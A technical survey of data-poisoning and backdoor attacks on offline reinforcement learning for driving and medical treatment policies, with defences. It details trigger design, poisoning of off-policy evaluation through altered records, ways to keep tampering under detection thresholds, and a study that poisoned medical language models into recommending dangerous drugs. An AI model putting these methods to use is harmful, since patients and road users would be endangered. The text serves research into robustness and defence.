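Coverage poisoning is the only one of these attacks with results for driving. The attacker sorts all state-action pairs into a few groups, such as driving straight or turning, and finds the rarest patterns in short sequences, usually of five steps. The attacker then alters those records slightly so that they fall into common groups. A learner that loses most of its examples of an unusual turn has little data from which to learn how to make one.

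Gaps in coverage compound over a sequence. If a good policy would choose the action at each of five steps twice as often as the recorded drivers did, it would produce the whole sequence 2⁵, or 32, times as often as they did. The paper shows that the upper limit on the learner's error can grow at this exponential rate, though the actual error may be smaller.

The paper's headline result, a 90 percent loss of reward from poisoning 1 percent of the data, is an average over driving and three robot tasks. It assumes an attacker who first trains a program on the clean data, then sorts the records using what that program has learned. On the driving task alone, this attack cut the average score of four learners from 283 to 46, a loss of about 85 percent. When the attacker sorted the raw data instead, the score fell to 92, a loss of 68 percent.

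These percentages are much higher than BAFFLE's 47.4 percent partly because the two studies measure loss from different baselines. The coverage study uses a score of zero, while Gong and colleagues use the worst policy's score of −143. Measured from zero, BAFFLE's average loss on driving would be 70 percent. Coverage poisoning achieved about the same loss from the raw data with a tenth as many altered records.

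Coverage poisoning is less dangerous on the road than a backdoor because it has no trigger. The program drives badly all the time, so a developer who tests it will not release it. An attacker could still use coverage poisoning to waste a competitor's money, or perhaps use a weaker form that damages only rare manoeuvres the tests leave out. The experiments did not try this weaker form.

Zhao and colleagues made their backdoor more efficient by choosing records with large temporal-difference errors, as Qiu and colleagues did in their attack without a trigger. The backdoor's trigger sets one measurement to a high but normal value and leaves related measurements unchanged. The false action stays close to the recorded one, so a pessimistic learner does not reject it as unfamiliar.

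On a simulated walking robot, the CS-GBA trigger lowered conservative Q-learning's score from 3,430 to 452 when it appeared at every tenth step. BAFFLE, with twice the budget, lowered the score only to 1,336. When the CS-GBA trigger appeared at every twentieth step, the score was 3,166, so the backdoor had almost no effect. On a running robot, even the more frequent trigger lowered the score only from 4,726 to 2,873. Setting off this backdoor in a car would require falsifying a live sensor reading, which is harder than driving past.

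The policy contrast attack trains one policy to do badly and several to do well. It raises the rewards for actions similar to the bad policy's and lowers the rewards for actions similar to those of the good ones. Over six combinations of robot dataset and learner, the attack reduced the total score by 32 percent, compared with 15 percent for reversing randomly chosen rewards. One learner's score fell from 80 to 32, while another's fell only from 91 to 76. Simpler attacks did more damage in two of the six cases.

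The attack would probably do less harm to a pessimistic learner trained on the logs of competent drivers than it did in the experiments on these robot datasets, which contain a lot of mediocre behaviour.

In their paper on the SAPA attack, He and colleagues note that driving datasets often contain only what the driver saw and did, with no rewards. The attacker trains a scoring program on a small set of expert examples, then estimates how much each action contributed to the success of a whole trajectory. The estimate uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a member adds to every possible group. The attacker then replaces the actions that contributed most with harmful ones.

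Scores fell by roughly three-quarters or more on all three robots. The score for conservative Q-learning on a hopping robot, for example, fell from 107 to 23. Falsifying randomly chosen actions lowered the same score to 32, so careful selection added comparatively little damage. Without knowing what share of actions was changed, we cannot say whether SAPA is more efficient than the other attacks. He and colleagues cite driving as their motivation but did not run driving experiments.

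### From simulators to real cars

The three driving experiments show that offline learners can pick up dangerous behaviour from false records, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could make a commercial car drive dangerously in this way.

Simulated sensors are one reason for doubt, though they matter more for some triggers than for others. A small patch in a 48-by-48 image might be lost among the details, shadows and glare of a real camera image. But every self-driving car has to detect passing cars, so better sensors would probably make that trigger easier to recognise. When Chen and colleagues simulated fog by deleting 5 percent of the distance readings, the simultaneous pass still caused failures on 89 percent of trips on the medium map, though real sensor errors are more varied.

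The datasets were also small. Even at half a second per record, BAFFLE's 100,000 records would be only about 14 hours of driving, so an attacker falsifying 10 percent of them had to falsify less than an hour and a half. Falsifying the same share of a 10,000-hour dataset would take 1,000 hours of convincing false driving data, which only a major supplier could deliver without attracting attention.

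A real attacker might not need 10 percent, however. Chen and colleagues found that simultaneous passes made up 0.13 percent of all passes in recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. If other vehicles pass a car 20 times an hour, 10,000 hours of driving would contain about 260 genuine examples of the trigger. An attacker might have to outweigh only those, as with the rarely used treatment B. But a neural network also learns from similar situations, and nobody has shown in these driving experiments that a few hundred false records would be enough.

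Although the trigger is rare, the developer could also discover the backdoor during testing. At 20 passes an hour, one car would meet a simultaneous pass by chance about once every 38 hours. A test fleet of 100 cars on similar roads would meet one two or three times an hour. If the backdoor responded to even a fraction of these, the developer would see unexplained swerves before selling any cars. A more complicated trigger would appear less often by chance, but in the experiments such triggers also worked less reliably.

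Both driving backdoors assume that the attacker can set the reward. A developer who calculates rewards from the logged events would overwrite the false ones, and a swerve that took the car off the road would then earn a penalty. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to falsify what happened next, so that the swerve appeared to end well. The false action can also expose the tampering if the next state is left unchanged, as it is in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. A driving log altered in the same way could show a car carrying straight on with its wheels turned hard left.

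Finally, the learned policy in Chen and colleagues' experiment controlled the steering directly, with no safety check on its commands. A developer can add hand-written rules that block certain commands, such as a sharp turn towards a barrier or an occupied lane. These rules would probably stop many of the planted left turns. They would be less useful against planted braking, because a car must be able to brake hard when its program detects a danger, and it is difficult to write a rule that separates false alarms from real ones.

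None of these studies documents the poisoning of a driving system in use on public roads. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier physical tests and left such tests for later work. Someone may have poisoned a real system without it becoming public, since a company that found false records in its data would have little reason to announce it.

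## False medical records and how they distort a treatment policy

People have falsified hospital records many times, to hide mistakes or cover up drug thefts. There appears to be no public case of someone falsifying them to mislead a program that learns treatments, but a false entry affects such a program in the same way whatever the motive. False records can do harm twice, because researchers train a treatment policy on hospital records and then usually use hospital records again to decide whether it is good enough to try on patients.

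### Ways into the record

| Way in | Example | False part of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Altered chart entry | Somebody changes a high lactate result to a normal one | State and next state, and the reward if it depends on lactate |
| Altered dose entry | The chart shows twice the dose that the nurse gave | Action |
| Tampered device command | A pump delivers half the dose on the chart | Action, if the dataset's action means the dose delivered |
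| Billing code shaded for payment | A coder adds a diagnosis that the patient does not have | State |
| Biased feedback | A reviewer gives high marks to bad advice | Reward |

The effect of an altered drug order on the training data depends on when it was changed. If an intruder changes an order from 50 mg to 500 mg before the nurse gives the drug, the chart may accurately record the larger dose and the harm it did. If somebody changes the entry after the patient has received 50 mg, the record becomes false evidence that 500 mg is safe.

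One false measurement can affect many transitions. Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each stay into hours and carried the last value forward whenever an hour had no new measurement. If a false lactate result entered such a dataset and the next test came six hours later, six hourly states would be false. Their reward also depended on changes in lactate, so the false result would raise the reward for the treatment given when lactate seemed to fall and lower it for the treatment given when lactate seemed to rise again.

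Tampering with a pump misleads the learner about a drug's strength. If the pump delivers half the norepinephrine that the chart shows, patients appear to need twice as much as they do. A policy learned from those records would recommend doses that are too high when the pump works properly.

Hospitals are often paid more when their billing codes list more diagnoses, and researchers use the same codes to describe how ill patients are. Suppose that 30 percent of moderately ill patients and 50 percent of severely ill patients die, regardless of when they start vasopressin. One hospital starts the drug early, and its coders add diagnoses that make some moderately ill patients look severely ill. If half of its apparently severe cases are really moderate, 40 percent of that group will die. Early vasopressin will then seem to save one in ten severely ill patients, compared with hospitals that start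 it late and code honestly.

The vasopressin study described patients partly by the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score for long-term illnesses based on diagnosis codes. The average score was 2 in the Pennsylvania hospitals and 5 in the other two outside datasets, yet the Pennsylvania patients had the highest death rate of the three, at 43 percent. The difference in scores may be real, since long-term illness is distinct from the severity of shock. Different coding habits could also produce it, even if no one entered a false code.

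Biased feedback is a greater threat to programs that learn from people's ratings, such as chatbots that give medical advice, than to sepsis policies, whose rewards usually come from survival and measurements.

### Falsified records in real hospitals

A nurse at a veterans' hospital in Miami altered the records of a patient in surgical intensive care. As a result, the patient did not receive appropriate treatment and later died, according to vLex's *Former Dept. of Veterans Affairs nurse falsified records*. The nurse then altered more records. Dark Reading's *Former Department of Veterans Affairs Nurse Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison* (2016) reports that the nurse pleaded guilty and had interfered with the hospital's investigation of the death.

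Suppose the first false entries made an unstable patient look stable, and the patient died without treatment. The record would misstate the patient's condition but correctly show the missing treatment and the death. A learner trained on it would overestimate the danger of leaving stable patients untreated.

Drug theft falsifies the actions in the data, which are the treatments recorded for each patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a nurse who stole hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. The charts often showed twice the usual dose, and somebody appeared to have written a 2 over a 1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Emergency Department Nurse Sentenced to 3 Years After Stealing Pain Medication* (2023) describes an Indiana nurse who tampered with vials of painkillers for more than a year and injected patients with saline.

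These errors do not cancel out, because a thief has a reason to overstate the dose a patient received but not to understate it. A learner would attribute the effects of a small dose, or of none, to a large one. It would underestimate how well large doses relieve pain and how often they stop a patient's breathing, and both mistakes would lead it to recommend doses that are too large.

In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a Houston liver surgeon with falsifying records in a way that made patients ineligible for donated organs. KPRC 2's *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care* (2026) reports that he faces five counts and pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said that everything he did was lawful and in good faith, according to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*. ABC13's *Memorial Hermann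 doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* reports that the hospital had earlier said a physician made inappropriate changes to the donor acceptance criteria in the national transplant database. If the charges are true, the state in those records was false, because the database described patients as unable to accept organs they could have accepted.

None of these people needed to break into a computer system from outside. Each case came to light through a person's conduct or a patient's death, and researchers who download a hospital's data years later may never hear about it.

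### Hypothetical attacks on medical AI

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 earlier security studies to construct eight scenarios of deliberate attacks on medical AI. They did not carry out any of the attacks, and they describe the scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

In two scenarios, an insider corrupts reinforcement learning by falsifying the reward. In one, the insider gives false feedback to a program that schedules operating rooms, so that it favours certain providers. In the other, the insider adds 100 to 200 biased ratings to the 1,000 to 5,000 examples that a hospital uses to adapt a medical chatbot, which then recommends particular drugs.

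A third scenario resembles the Houston case but has a different aim. An insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical transplant records so that a program trained on them favours certain centres or patients. In a fourth, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms. The estimated total cost is $20,000 to $200,000. An entry such as "patient reports chest pain" would be true, but a dataset that turned it into "patient has chest pain" would contain a false state. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in both scenarios.

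Abtahi and colleagues also claim, more generally, that 100 to 500 false samples can compromise a medical AI system however large its dataset is. This is plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger, since few genuine records would contradict the false ones. It is wrong for attacks that have to shift an average. Five false survivors were enough to promote treatment B when 40 patients had received it, but would make almost no difference among 40,000. The reinforcement learning results they cite also come from simulations, with 150 to 300 false episodes among 10,000 to 50,000, or between 0.3 and 3 percent of the data. Those shares are small, but the results don't show that the share is irrelevant.

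Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models on harmful answers to questions about real hospital notes. The models learned to recommend dangerous drug combinations and unnecessary scans, while their scores on standard medical questions hardly changed. The attack worked better as the share of harmful answers rose, and for X-rays and CT scans it reached its full effect only when about 75 percent of the answers were harmful. These models learned by copying answers rather than from rewards, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about treatment policies.

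*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) describes attacks that altered the answers given to an already trained program that predicts a person's risk of dying. The attacks succeeded in 33 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the method. They were test-time attacks and did not poison the training data.

### Judging a policy that nobody can try

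Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using records made under a different policy, in this case the doctors' usual practice. Researchers usually rely on it because they cannot test such policies directly on intensive care patients (*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, 2026). A false estimate could lead a hospital to try a bad policy or reject a good one, so an attacker might do harm by falsifying the records used for evaluation, without changing what the program learns.

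Researchers still rely heavily on these estimates. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that their vasopressin rule would earn 31 more points of reward than the doctors had (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52). *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a second program chooses among them by estimated value. The evidence that this policy does better than doctors also consists of estimates from old records.

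The simplest approach would be to look only at patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. But doctors follow some recommendations more often in certain patients than in others, so these patients may not represent everyone. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of [ probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action ÷ probability that the doctors would choose it ]

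If the new policy always recommends a single action, a patient who received anything else at any step has a weight of zero. A patient who received a recommended but unusual series of treatments has a large weight, and stands in for similar patients whose doctors chose differently. The plain estimate, for N patients, is:

plain estimate = (sum of weight × outcome) ÷ N

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, describes this estimate as unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many datasets. That requires the correct probabilities for the doctors' choices. In any one dataset, the estimate can be far off if a few patients have very large weights. Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which Kalimouttou and colleagues used, divides by the total weight instead:

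normalised estimate = (sum of weight × outcome) ÷ (sum of weights)

This makes the estimate an average of the observed outcomes, so it cannot fall outside their range. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the estimate has some bias but usually varies less from one dataset to another.

A direct method uses no weights. It fits a formula for the value of each action, much as a learner does, and calculates what the new policy would earn. The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. It starts with the value that the formula predicts and uses weighted patients to correct the formula's errors. When survival at the end is the only reward and the formula gives every patient the same chance of surviving, the method reduces to:

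doubly robust estimate = predicted value + (sum of weight × [outcome − predicted value]) ÷ N

A doubly robust estimate of a treatment policy's value is right on average if either the formula that predicts patients' outcomes or the estimated probabilities of each treatment are correct. This protects against an honest mistake in one of them, but not against tampering, because someone who falsifies the records can make both wrong.

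### What one altered record can do

Suppose 1,000 patients each receive two treatments, and a new policy recommends one option at each step. Doctors chose the recommended option with probability 0.2 each time, so 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 patients match the policy at both steps, and 20 of them survived. Each matching patient has a weight of 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) = 25. With survival counted as 1 and death as 0, the plain estimate divides the survivors' total weight by the number of patients, giving 20 × 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5. The normalised estimate divides by the total weight of the matching patients, 40 × 25 = 1,000, so it is also 0.5.

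Researchers have to estimate the probability of 0.2 because the chart does not contain it. They usually do this by training a program to predict what doctors do for patients in each state. If somebody changes one survivor's blood pressure readings so that the patient appears not to have needed the treatment, the program may estimate that doctors would have given it only 1 percent of the time at each step. The patient's weight would then rise from 25 to 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01), or 10,000.

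If the other weights stay the same, the plain estimate becomes (19 × 25 + 10,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 10.5, although a survival rate cannot exceed 1. The normalised estimate becomes 10,475 ÷ 10,975, or 0.95. A policy under which half the patients survive now appears to save nearly all of them, even though the altered patient's treatment and survival are recorded correctly.

The table also shows the effect of altering the record of a patient who died. The doubly robust results assume that the formula predicts a 45 percent chance of survival for everyone.

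| Method | True records | One survivor's record altered | One dead patient's record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 0.50 | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| Normalised (WIS) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust | 0.50 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

A survival rate of 10.5 or −4 is impossible, so the researchers would know something had gone wrong. The normalised estimate of 0.95 is harder to recognise as wrong because it could be true. A smaller change could also make the doubly robust estimate wrong but believable. If the dead patient's weight rose only to 1,000, that estimate would fall to about 0.06.

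A check on the weights would expose this crude attack. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about as much information as the actual, unequally weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size falls from 40 to 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one person. A more careful attacker could alter ten survivors' records so that their estimated probabilities fell only from 0.2 to 0.1. Each of their weights would rise to 100 and the normalised estimate would rise to 0.71, but the effective sample size would still be about 26.

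Falsifying outcomes is simpler. If somebody recorded ten of the 20 deaths as survivals, every method in the table would give 0.75, and none of the weights would be unusual. Only 1 percent of the patients' records would be false, but as with treatment B, the answer depends on only 40 patients.

Longer treatments make the problem worse. If doctors' decisions matched the policy with a probability of 0.2 on each of seven days, only about one patient in 78,000 would receive the treatment it recommends on all seven.

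### An attack on simulated cancer and HIV patients

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested how far an attacker could shift such estimates. Their attack, DOPE, assumes that the attacker has the dataset and the policy being evaluated, and knows how the researchers estimate the doctors' behaviour and the value of each action. Lobo and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic in medicine, where researchers often publish models so that others can check them.

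The attacker can alter only a set share of the transitions, and can move each one only a set distance. In the experiments the attacker changed states but left actions and rewards alone. The attack works as follows:

1. Calculate how much the estimate would change if each record's state changed slightly, including the effect on the fitted formulas.
2. Select the records with the most influence, up to the permitted share.
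3. Move each selected state as far as the limit allows, in the direction that shifts the estimate as desired.
4. Shorten the moves if the full distance does not have the intended effect.

This shortcut avoids testing every possible set of records, which would take far too long. It may miss the most harmful attack, so a perfect attacker could do at least as much harm as the results show.

The cancer simulator represents a tumour with four numbers and has two options, giving chemotherapy or withholding it. The HIV simulator represents the patient's condition with six numbers and has four treatment options. The researchers simulated 500 cancer patients for 30 steps each and 1,000 HIV patients for 50 steps each. They also tested three non-medical tasks, including Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill.

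The paper's headline result is that altering 3 to 5 percent of the states in the HIV task caused an error of more than 340 percent. The main results instead list the altered share as 1.0, which would literally mean every record. But an appendix gives an error of 334 percent for the same method with 5 percent of the records altered, so the headline is roughly right.

The large error came from Bellman residual minimisation, not importance sampling. This direct method looks for the values that best satisfy the Bellman equation. The table gives the main results as ranges of percentage error. The two per-decision methods weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, and the consistent version also normalises the weights at each step.

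| Method | Cancer | HIV | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.9–1.0 | 343–441 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Normalised importance sampling (WIS) | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 100 |
| Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) | 9–11 | 1.4–2.4 | 98–100 |
| Consistent per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 47–99 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 3.4–3.7 | 140–893 | 0.02–0.03 |

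In the HIV task, the attack was designed to lower the estimate. A fall of 334 percent would turn an estimate of +100 into −234, so researchers would probably reject a policy that works well. The cancer results are much less alarming because no method was off by more than about 11 percent.

WIS and CPDIS were generally the most resilient methods, though both failed on Mountain Car. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising the weights limits the influence of any one record, but the worked example shows that this protection can fail when one weight is large enough. Another likely reason for their resilience is that a normalised estimate cannot leave the range of the observed results. If most simulated patients end up with similar total rewards, false weights can do little to change the estimate. In a hospital dataset where each patient either survives or dies, the range covers every possible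 answer, so it gives no protection. When the only reward is for survival at the end of the stay, CPDIS gives the same estimate as WIS, and PDIS gives the same estimate as plain importance sampling.

Lobo and colleagues limited the weight at each step by never letting an estimated probability fall below 0.01, the same value as in the example with one altered survivor. This did not stop the attack, because the weights multiply over the steps. In a simple balancing task, PDIS's error still exceeded 4 billion percent.

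The permitted changes could be fairly large. In the main results, the attacker could change a state by up to half the typical distance between two states, measured as the sum of the differences in every measurement, and could apply the whole change to one measurement. With six unrelated, normally distributed measurements on the same scale, the attacker could shift one by about 3.5 standard deviations. A laboratory result that far from its true value might well look strange to a doctor.

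However, standard software for finding unusual records did little to identify the false ones. When 5 percent of the HIV records were altered to attack the doubly robust method, one program found 47 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the genuine records, so only about one in seven flagged records was false. Another program found 8 percent of the altered records and flagged 7 percent of the genuine ones, which is hardly better than chance.

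In one way, the tests were easier for the evaluation methods than a real hospital would be, because the simulated doctors almost always followed the policy under evaluation. In the main HIV test, they chose at random on only one step in ten. In a separate test, raising the share of random choices from 5 to 25 percent increased the doubly robust method's error from 118 to 1,489 percent. The OVISS study of vasopressin found that real doctors can differ from a learned policy far more than this.

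### Weak estimates from honest records

In real hospital data, the effective sample size can be tiny even without an attacker. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients from a larger Korean registry. Each patient received only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, as in the worked example. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent, or about 94 patients. Rhee ruled out importance sampling because the minimum set for the study was 48 times higher.

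Pei and colleagues note a similar problem in sepsis, where doctors make many decisions during a stay and a few patients can end up with most of the weight. A very small effective sample is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but it can also occur with unaltered records, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the data.

Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method that uses the Bellman equation with the policy's own next action rather than the best one. With a reward that also penalised early worsening, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. But the reward depended on how disabled patients were three months later, which partly reflected how ill they had been at the start. Rhee trained a program to predict each patient's disability from information other than treatment, and subtracted the prediction. After a similar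 correction to the penalty for early worsening, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

Someone could also manipulate this correction. The final reward depends on predicted disability minus actual disability, both scored from 0 to 6, with the difference divided by 6. If somebody exaggerated a patient's initial illness enough to raise the prediction by one point, the reward would rise by about 0.17. Doing this for 6 percent of the patients who received one treatment would raise its average reward by 0.01, as much as the whole apparent improvement. A hospital that exaggerated illness in its records to receive higher payments could cause this without intending to influence any program.

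Some researchers also test policies on simulated patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, notes that WIS becomes unreliable when a policy departs from what doctors do, and that a simulation is only as good as its model of the patient. It concludes that agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but when researchers build the simulator and calculate WIS from the same file, false records can push both estimates in the same direction. The agreement between the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates for Pei and colleagues' policy has the same limitation.

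Records from other hospitals are a better check, because an attacker would have to falsify those too. For example, somebody who falsified only the California records used to learn the vasopressin rule could have changed the rule, but not the outside records the researchers used to evaluate it.

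## Defences and how well they work

Records from other hospitals are a useful check only if nobody has falsified those too. Other defences also depend on assumptions about the attacker. Robust training assumes false records conflict with the true ones around them. Certification assumes the attacker changed only a limited number of records. Detection assumes false records leave a recognisable pattern, and checks on the records themselves assume some independent evidence of what happened survives. An attacker who knows which defence a developer uses can try to break its assumption.

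### Giving suspicious records less influence

The theory of uncertainty weighting requires the learner to know roughly how corrupt the data are, and the exact weights are hard to calculate for a neural network. In their practical version, Ye and colleagues train ten networks to estimate Q(s, a) from the same records and use the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. The learner divides each record's squared error by σ², where

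σ = μ × (standard deviation of the ten estimates), kept between 1 and 10

and μ is a setting that the researchers choose. If the standard deviation for some record is 4 and μ is 0.5, σ is 2 and the record counts a quarter as much as usual.

Ye and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. They corrupted the rewards or the next states in 10 to 30 percent of the records, at random in half of the 12 tests and adversarially in the other half. The weighted learner's average total reward was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same learner with equal weights. Just over half of that gain came from two tests. In one of those two, a learner with no defence against corruption did slightly better than the weighted one.

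The researchers also tuned μ separately for each test. A hospital could not easily do this, because comparing settings means trying the resulting policies on patients or estimating their value from records that may be false. Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect sign of corruption. If ten false records of survival all favour treatment B, all ten networks may learn that B works. Accurate records of an unusual treatment can also produce disagreement, and the learner then discounts them.

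Yang and colleagues took a different starting point, which is that imitation is hard to corrupt. Random changes to 30 percent of the records lowered the average score of plain imitation by only 0.4 percent. But it scored just 24 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Implicit Q-learning, which favours the recorded actions that seem to have worked, scored 44. They made it more robust with three changes:

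1. The learner rescales every measurement to the same average and spread, so that those with large numbers do not dominate.
2. It penalises large errors less. Ordinary training squares each error x. The replacement, called the Huber loss, is x²/(2δ) for errors up to a threshold δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond it. With δ = 1, an error of 10 costs 9.5 instead of 100.
3. It trains several networks and uses one of their lower estimates of each action's value. The networks tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so those actions look less attractive.

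Of the changes the researchers removed one at a time, the Huber loss made the most difference. False next states produce a few extreme values, and with a squared loss those few records dominate the estimate.

With all three changes, the average score rose from 43.6 to 60.0 under random corruption and from 33.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption. The same method scored about 72 on clean data. The changes helped most against false next states. On a walking robot with random corruption, for example, the score rose from 18 to 78. When the researchers falsified the current state instead, it rose only from 27 to 28. This is a serious weakness for medicine and driving, because exaggerated billing codes, dishonest image labels and misread signs all falsify states.

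### Changing how the networks learn

Xu and Chen left the records' weights alone and changed the procedure that adjusts the network. They suspected that false records lead training to a fragile solution, where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases its error. Sharpness-aware training looks for more stable solutions in two steps:

1. Move the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest.
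2. Calculate the correction needed at that worse point, and apply it to the original parameters.

This roughly doubles the computation per update, though Xu and Chen used it for only one of the learner's networks. In their robot tests, they falsified either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards.

Under adversarial corruption, sharpness-aware training raised the average score of implicit Q-learning from 22.5 to 36.0. Nearly half of that gain came from a single test, in which the score rose from 16 to 55 but varied widely between the three runs. The method added much less to robust implicit Q-learning, whose average rose from 38.2 to 40.1. In Xu and Chen's results, the robust version did worse with sharpness-aware training in four of its 12 tests, although they describe the improvements as consistent.

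Another option is to let the policy keep learning after its offline training. In *Robust Policy Expansion*, He and colleagues studied this in a setting where the new records could be corrupt as well. Their simulated robots acted in an accurate environment, but the researchers randomly corrupted 30 percent of the offline data and half of the new trajectories before the learner used them.

They found that corruption leaves a policy with a small chance of choosing many different bad actions. During offline tests this does little harm, because the program always takes its preferred action. Once it starts exploring, it wastes time on the bad ones. Their method therefore keeps the old policy fixed and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the program usually takes the one with the higher estimated value. It also applies a correction based on

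(value of the action − value of the state) ÷ probability that the policy would choose the action

If an action looks worse than average and the policy rarely chooses it, the action gets a large negative correction, so the program almost never tries it.

Robust implicit Q-learning averaged 58.4, and ordinary further training lowered the score to 54.9. Adding a second policy without the correction raised it to 66.6, and the full method reached 75.2. False states were again the hardest to handle. On two of the three robots, further training lowered the score even with the full method. The approach requires the program to explore, so in medicine and driving it would mostly suit simulators or experiments with strict limits.

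The table compares the four methods. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different scales, tests and versions of the learners.

| Defence | Corruption | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | Random and adversarial | 1,084 | 2,213 |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | Random | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | Adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 |
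| Sharpness-aware training, added to implicit Q-learning | Random | 34.5 | 44.4 |
| Sharpness-aware training, added to implicit Q-learning | Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Sharpness-aware training, added to the robust version | Random | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Sharpness-aware training, added to the robust version | Adversarial | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Second policy with correction, during further training | Random | 54.9 | 75.2 |

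All these results come from simulated robots, not medical or driving data. The researchers also scored the policies in ordinary conditions, without a trigger, so the scores do not show whether any of the methods would remove a backdoor.

### Guarantees from a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change the result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, obtain such a proof by training many policies on separate parts of the data and letting them vote:

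1. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, using only the contents of that trajectory.
2. The developer trains one policy on each group.
3. In each situation, the program takes the action that most of the policies choose.

The formula must assign each trajectory to a group without using any information about the others. If the developer instead divided a list into 50 equal parts, one extra trajectory at the top could push others into different groups and affect many policies. With the fixed formula, adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one policy, though altering one can affect two because its new contents may put it in a different group.

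Suppose 32 of the 50 policies vote to brake behind the slowing lorry, 14 to carry on and four to change lanes. Each policy that switches from braking to carrying on reduces the lead of 18 votes by two, so if eight switch, braking still wins by 24 votes to 22. The decision is therefore safe against any eight additions or deletions, or any four alterations. Even if the developer's dataset is already corrupted, training on the true one would have led to the same action, provided the two differ by at most eight additions or deletions.

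Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a simulator of motorway driving. With 50 policies, the average driving decision was safe against about seven or eight changes, depending on the learning algorithm. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the average was only about two. Averages can also hide the most dangerous moments, because the vote may be close when the ball is about to reach the paddle and one wrong move would lose it.

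Adding up the votes from several recent moments strengthened the guarantee in Freeway, where the right action often stays the same for a while. In the driving simulator, where the right action changes quickly, voting on each moment separately scored 29.1, about the same as the 28.9 of a single policy trained on all the data. Adding up the votes from the last four moments cut the score to 13.4.

Wu and colleagues trained each of the method's 50 policies for as many steps as an ordinary policy, so training took about 50 times as much computation. A version that chose how many recent moments to count also took longer to play the games, needing 79 seconds instead of 2.5 for Freeway and 108 seconds instead of 2 for Breakout. Splitting the data can also produce worse policies. In Breakout, voting on each moment separately scored 60 points on average, compared with 98 for ordinary training, although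 both scores varied a lot.

Small groups are a problem for rare treatments. If the 40 patients who received treatment B were spread over 50 groups at random, about 22 groups would contain none of them. Turning five recorded deaths into survivals could affect at most ten of the 50 policies, so the attack probably wouldn't change the result of the vote. But B would probably lose the vote even if it were the better treatment.

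The method could certify against changes to at most about 0.02 percent of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01 percent in Breakout. The driving backdoors described earlier used at least 10 percent. With that many false drives, every group would receive some, and all 50 policies might vote to swerve when the trigger appeared.

### Guarantees from random noise

Liu and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers more poisoned data but is weaker. Their method uses differential privacy, a technique developed to prevent a trained program from revealing any one person's data. During training, the learner limits how much each record can change the network and adds random noise. A few altered records can then only slightly change the probability of learning any particular policy.

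If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, the guarantee has the form

average reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−k) × (average reward on clean data − b × δ)

The number k grows with the number of altered records, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the privacy limit fails. If δ is negligible and k is 0.69, the policy is guaranteed to keep at least half of its average reward. Liu and colleagues report that their method can guarantee this with up to 7 percent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA.

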